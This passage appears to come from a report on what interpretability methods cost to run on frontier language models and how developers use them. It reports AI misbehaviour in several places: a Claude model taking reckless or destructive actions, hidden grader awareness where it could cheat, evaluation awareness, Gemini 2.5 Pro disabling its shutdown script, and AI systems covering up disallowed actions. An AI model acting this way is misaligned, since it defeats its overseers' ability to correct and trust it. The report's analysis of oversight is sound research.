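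On 15 graphs that people had annotated, a judge correctly matched latents to the automatic groups 81–83% of the time, against 67% for human groups of similar size. This comparison favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the judge reads. When the judge instead picked out text that makes a group's latents fire, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group.

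The method also found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The method does not account for which layer and token each latent belongs to, or how the latents influence one another.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses some of that information by grouping neurons according to which input tokens drive them and which outputs they promote, so the evidence isn't limited to a short excerpt around each firing. This matters because, after the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens became less and less sufficient to explain why a neuron fired. For eight groups in the Texas circuit, a language model's labels predicted the input side about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78)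 and the output side better (0.81 and 0.65). A person still had to choose the number of groups.

Automation also lets researchers search many graphs for something unexpected. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated latents for rivers before the model wrote "Fork", which suggests that it was already planning to name a river. The annotation cost about $50, while doing it by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours. But nobody read the other 990 graphs, so we don't know how many interesting ones the rating missed.

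### Labelling only what the question needs

Most questions involve only a small part of a dictionary. A pruned attribution graph may have 55 to 236 nodes, and a comparison of two models can produce a shortlist of 1,000 latents. For 1,000 latents, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent would cost about $6, and even Parkhamchuk and Payne's would cost at most $1,700.

Collecting the excerpts then becomes the larger expense, since scanning a billion tokens costs $490 however few latents are labelled. Liu and colleagues avoid the scan by inserting every token into a very short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and recording which tokens make the latent fire. For the reference model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, this takes about a minute on one H100 and costs five cents. After the agent had refined them, descriptions that started from this evidence scored 88.5%, compared with 91.4%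 for those that started from ordinary text. Templates this short probably fail for latents that depend on a long context, which may include many that matter for safety.

A small random sample of latents is enough to judge a dictionary as a whole. Ghilardi and colleagues labelled and scored 64 latents from each of their SAEs. Doing the same for all 61 layers of the reference model would cost about $2 in tokens, and would give each layer's share of latents with a good label to within about 12 percentage points.

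Labelling on demand doesn't help an analyst who wants to search a dictionary for a topic, because the search needs existing labels to match against. EleutherAI suggests searching inexpensive labels first, then using more expensive methods on whatever looks relevant. On the reference model, 16 million untested labels would cost $1,800, plus $490 for the scan. The search would still miss relevant latents whose labels are wrong, and testing only the search results can't reveal them.

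## What developers and outside researchers run on frontier models

On their largest models, developers mostly run the methods that need little compute, such as probes, steering and text descriptions of activations. Some also train a dictionary on a single layer. The dictionaries that cover every layer were trained on smaller or older models. Developers rarely publish how much compute this work takes, so the last column of the table gives the compute needed to run the same method on the reference model.

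| Model studied | Method | Layers covered | Cost on the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe | One | About $1, plus labels |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probe | All | About $1, plus labels |
| Claude Mythos Preview | SAE | One | $1,650 with 1 million latents, $96,000 with 16 million |
| GPT-4 | SAE, 16 million latents | One | $96,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT, 30 million latents | All | $1.1 million |

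### What Anthropic looks for in Claude

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long safety report, with each major model, and the 2026 cards include interpretability results. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that the company trained an SAE on one layer of Claude Mythos Preview, about two thirds of the way through the model. The company then used gradients to find the latents that most affected the model's behavior. The labels on these latents included "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor".

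Using a late layer also saves memory, because the backward pass can stop at the layer with the dictionary and so covers only the last third of the model. On the reference model, this partial pass over a 50,000-token agent transcript needs about 290 GB, which fits in the memory left on the 32 chips, while a full pass doesn't.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company's interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, the model also had a hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where it had a good chance of cheating the grader. It almost never put this awareness into words, and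 the effect was mostly on how it presented its work, not on the code itself.

By November, Anthropic was applying interpretability tools to every transcript in its automated behavioural audit. An investigator uses these tools to review each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect this awareness to something the model chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

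cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. One way to find out would be to repeat the audit while steering against the awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Suppose the audit has 3,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each. Generating them again on the reference model at a tenth of normal speed takes 53 H100-hours, or $160 before the extra attention compute. Even if Mythos needed 30 times as much, the repeat would cost less than $10,000. Compute can't be much of an obstacle here, although steering might not remove the awareness cleanly.

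Anthropic also planned to use steering as a safeguard. If someone used Fable 5 to help develop a frontier model, the safeguard would make the model's answers less effective without telling the user, through methods such as changed prompts, steering vectors or small finetuned additions. Anthropic estimated in the system card that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a strong public reaction, it replaced the hidden measures within 48 hours with a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8, according to a LessWrong commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*. Steering takes so little compute that developers can easily deploy it whether or not users would accept it.

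For detailed work on mechanisms, Anthropic's researchers have often gone back to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which already has trained dictionaries. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose. A latent for "correct answer" was usually still more active on the right option, so the model still seemed to represent which answer was correct. One refusal latent interacted with latents for harm and drew attention away from the right option, and steering against it restored accuracy to 93%.

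The study reused latents from an existing crosscoder, so the team didn't have to train a dictionary. It also explained why attention moved, which an ordinary attribution graph can't do. But a much newer Claude may not withhold answers in the same way.

### The cost of investigating an incident

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has recently put significant effort into investigating incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and which parts of its situation influenced its decision.

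The first step is to run the model on the transcript again and record its activations. For 50,000 tokens on the reference model, including attention, this takes about 11 seconds on one H100 and costs about a cent. Suppose the investigators then use a natural language autoencoder to describe every activation at one layer in 100 tokens:

50,000 × 100 = 5 million tokens

Generating these descriptions at a tenth of normal speed takes 1.8 H100-hours, which costs about $5. They are a hundred times as long as the transcript, and someone has to read them. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so having it read them once would cost $40. For all 61 layers, the descriptions would cost $325 to write and $2,440 to read.

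Describing only the moments around a decision is sensible, but investigators may pick the wrong moments, especially if the model formed its plan thousands of tokens before acting on it. Turn-averaged SAEs, which Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, may be another way to shorten the material. For a 50,000-token transcript with 100 turns, averaging the activations over each turn leaves 100 vectors per layer instead of 50,000. The average could hide a signal that lasted only a few tokens, much as an averaging probe can miss a short attack in a long prompt.

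### Two changes of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, says the team now works directly on safety problems. It tests its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for its real aims, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

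Weak results from SAEs were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 lowering SAE reconstruction error without knowing what level would be good enough, or for what. It expected classifiers built on SAE latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also points to the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

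The DeepMind team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody knew to look for. If researchers already know what they want to study, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends collecting a suitable dataset instead.

One investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not need access to the model's activations. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. Methods that use a model's internals took a lot of compute at that size, so the researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

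Anthropic changed its approach a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to split models into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of detail.

Lindsey is also concerned that reading a model's written reasoning will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Gemini investigation worked because the model's written reasoning showed its confusion, so the least compute-intensive method available to DeepMind in 2025 may not work as well on later models.

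### Whether compute was the reason

Compute seems to have been a secondary reason at DeepMind. The team mentions that complex methods took a lot of resources on Gemini 2.5 Pro and that simple ones need less computing power and software. But it mainly objected that SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. It says that nothing broke when researchers scaled SAEs to frontier models. The team also trained Gemma Scope 2, with over a trillion dictionary parameters, in the year of the pivot, which a group short of compute would be unlikely to do.

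Anthropic's leading reasons for the change concern usefulness and urgency. Compute is also unlikely to have forced it, judging by the estimates for the reference model. SAEs with 262,000 latents on all 61 layers take 0.4% as much compute as training the model. The same share for a model trained with 1e26 FLOP would cost about $670,000, which is what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in nine minutes.

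A dictionary with a billion latents on every layer of the reference model would cost about $860 million in total, which no interpretability team is likely to get. Compute therefore rules out full coverage, the most complete version of the old programme, and may have made that goal less attractive from the start. But it doesn't explain why a team would lose interest in dictionaries that cost a thousandth as much.

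The closest public figure for how much compute interpretability might get is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026. Suppose research takes a third of the company's spending of nearly $10 billion a quarter, and interpretability gets a tenth of the safety share. Both fractions are guesses. Then

$10 billion × 1/3 × 0.06 × 0.1 = $20 million a quarter

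That would pay for about 6.7 million H100-hours, or nearly four training runs of the reference model. It would be more than enough for everything in the table at the start of this section, but the full-coverage project would take almost 11 years.

Researchers are probably scarcer than chips. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability. Assuming one of them costs an employer $400,000 a year, three weeks of their time costs more than the $19,000 suite, so a method that takes a team six months to make useful is expensive even if it runs on a single chip.

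### The case for full decomposition

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues against the change. It claims that interpretability will lose if researchers judge it by the same measures as methods that only read a model's outputs, because interpretability has the extra burden of getting access to the internals. The projects that survive, it argues, are those that improved a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It criticizes natural language autoencoders, among other methods, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented.

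A commenter on DeepMind's post objects more broadly that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its practical effects. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They argue only that too many researchers already prefer it. According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead, for both technical and practical reasons.

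Cammarata makes the most optimistic case. He thinks neurons can be interpreted without a dictionary, and he expects AI agents to run the experiments on whole networks. His best example is InceptionV1, an early image model. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After he added ordinary improvements from later architectures, keeping the size and training data the same, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He says the modified network is the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands.

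An image classifier is still very different from a language model that works for hours as an agent. Cammarata's results on Kimi K3 are the strongest evidence so far that the approach works at frontier size, but readable neurons don't by themselves explain how a model reaches a decision.

Anthropic has also kept publishing research on full decomposition, but on a tiny scale. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study a one-layer transformer. They describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with an account of each part that holds in every context. They explain that even with a perfect dictionary, the connections between latents would be hard to read. All latents share the residual stream, which is much too narrow to keep them apart, so two unrelated latents can appear strongly connected.

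Calculating these connections takes surprisingly little compute. With 262,000 transcoder latents on each of the reference model's 61 layers, there are about

(16 million)² / 2 = 1.3e14

pairs. Multiplying the direction one latent writes by the direction another reads takes 2d FLOP, so all the direct connections take 1.8e18 FLOP, or about one H100-hour. Storing them at 2 bytes each would take around 256 TB. The hard part is deciding which of the 130 trillion numbers matter. Anthropic's earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many pairs were never active together in millions of tokens, so counting such pairs could remove a lot of them. It could also remove a connection that only matters in a rare and dangerous situation.

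Partial interpretability methods can't show that a model has no hidden goals, because each one tests only for what researchers choose to look for. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep working on full decomposition, but a weaker reason for a developer to make it their main programme while current models already need investigating.

### Obstacles besides arithmetic

A developer's serving software makes many interpretability methods hard to run. To save time, it combines several operations into one GPU routine, so some intermediate values never reach the chip's main memory. It processes requests from many users together, so a steering vector meant for one conversation must be kept from affecting the others. Serving also doesn't require a backward pass, so attribution patching and attribution graphs need separate software.

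Caching makes it harder to start a probe partway through a conversation. When a user or an agent continues a long conversation, the engine normally reuses stored attention data for the earlier text and computes only the new tokens, but it doesn't store the residual stream. A probe that runs from the beginning can save its own running totals, but an analyst who switches one on halfway through has to process the earlier text again. For a million-token transcript on the reference model, attention makes this cost about 15 times as much per token as a short prompt, though the total is only around $1.60. If the probe is supposed to stop an action in time, the delay matters more than the cost.

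Splitting a model over many chips limits how much an analyst can record. At half of peak speed, 32 H100s running the reference model process about 250,000 tokens a second. The table shows how fast they would produce data at 2 bytes per number.

| What the analyst records | Data per token | Data per second |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 14 KB | 3.6 GB |
| Residual stream, all layers | 875 KB | 220 GB |
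| All active routed and shared expert neurons | 2.2 MB | 550 GB |

The four servers can send about 1,600 GB a second between them, so moving every neuron's value would use a third of that capacity. The model also uses these links to send tokens to experts on other servers. Few storage systems could write the data that fast. Recording neurons on a large scale therefore requires slowing the model down, keeping only the strongest values, or processing the values on the chip that computed them.

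New releases limit how long the results stay useful. The first version of Fable and Mythos 5 came out on June 9, 2026, version 5.1 on September 1, and version 5.2 on November 9. The first was the latest version for 12 weeks and the second for 10. A $1.1 million CLT that lasts ten weeks costs about $16,000 a day, which Anthropic could easily afford. But the team also has to label the latents, find the ones that matter for safety, and check that the alarms work. If this takes two months, the results arrive just before the next version is released.

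Developers can save time by preparing before a model is finished. Anthropic trained its SAE for Mythos Preview on a snapshot from post-training, so it may not have had to wait for the final model. If successive versions share a pretrained base, adapting the old SAE would also save much of the work. Methods that need little setup cause the least delay, because a developer can refit a Jacobian lens or a set of probes within hours, as long as the labels still apply.

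### What outsiders can run

Users of closed models generally get text but not activations, so outsiders can't run even a linear probe on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the labs can tell whether Goodfire's findings about neurons apply to models with unpublished architectures. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's 43% figure for evaluation awareness, because they have only the transcripts and scores that the company chooses to publish.

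Researchers can in principle run every method on open-weight models. The minimum expense is renting enough chips to hold the weights. Kimi K2 needs 32 H100s, which at $3 per chip-hour cost $96 an hour or $2,300 a day, even if they are idle most of the time. Kimi K3's 5.6 TB of weights would nearly fill nine eight-chip servers, so a practical setup needs ten, at $240 an hour. Compressing K2's weights to 4 bits each would shrink them to about 520 GB, which fits on one server at $24 an hour. Compression changes the activations slightly, so a probe trained on the compressed model might need retraining for the original.

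Sharing a model avoids much of this waste. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded research service in the United States, keeps large open models loaded and runs researchers' experiments on them remotely, so researchers can read and change activations without renting a cluster. The benefit is large because most experiments are short. A researcher who needs one H100-hour of arithmetic a day would use about 0.1% of the capacity of a private 32-chip cluster.

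Some groups also release their trained tools. In 2025, Goodfire published SAEs for one layer of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released the code and fitted matrices for their J++ lens, and anyone can try it on Qwen3.6-27B through Neuronpedia. The largest Gemma 3 model that Google DeepMind's dictionaries cover also has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

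A well-funded university group could afford larger releases. On the reference model, a Jacobian lens would cost $100 to $400, and the suite with 262,000 latents per layer would cost about $28,000 with labels. These prices assume software that keeps 32 chips busy. The published CLT run on Llama-3.2-1B took seven times as long as estimated from the arithmetic. At that efficiency, training the suite alone would cost over $130,000. An engineer who reduced the factor from seven to two would save about $95,000 on the first run, and each group that later used the code would save the same amount.
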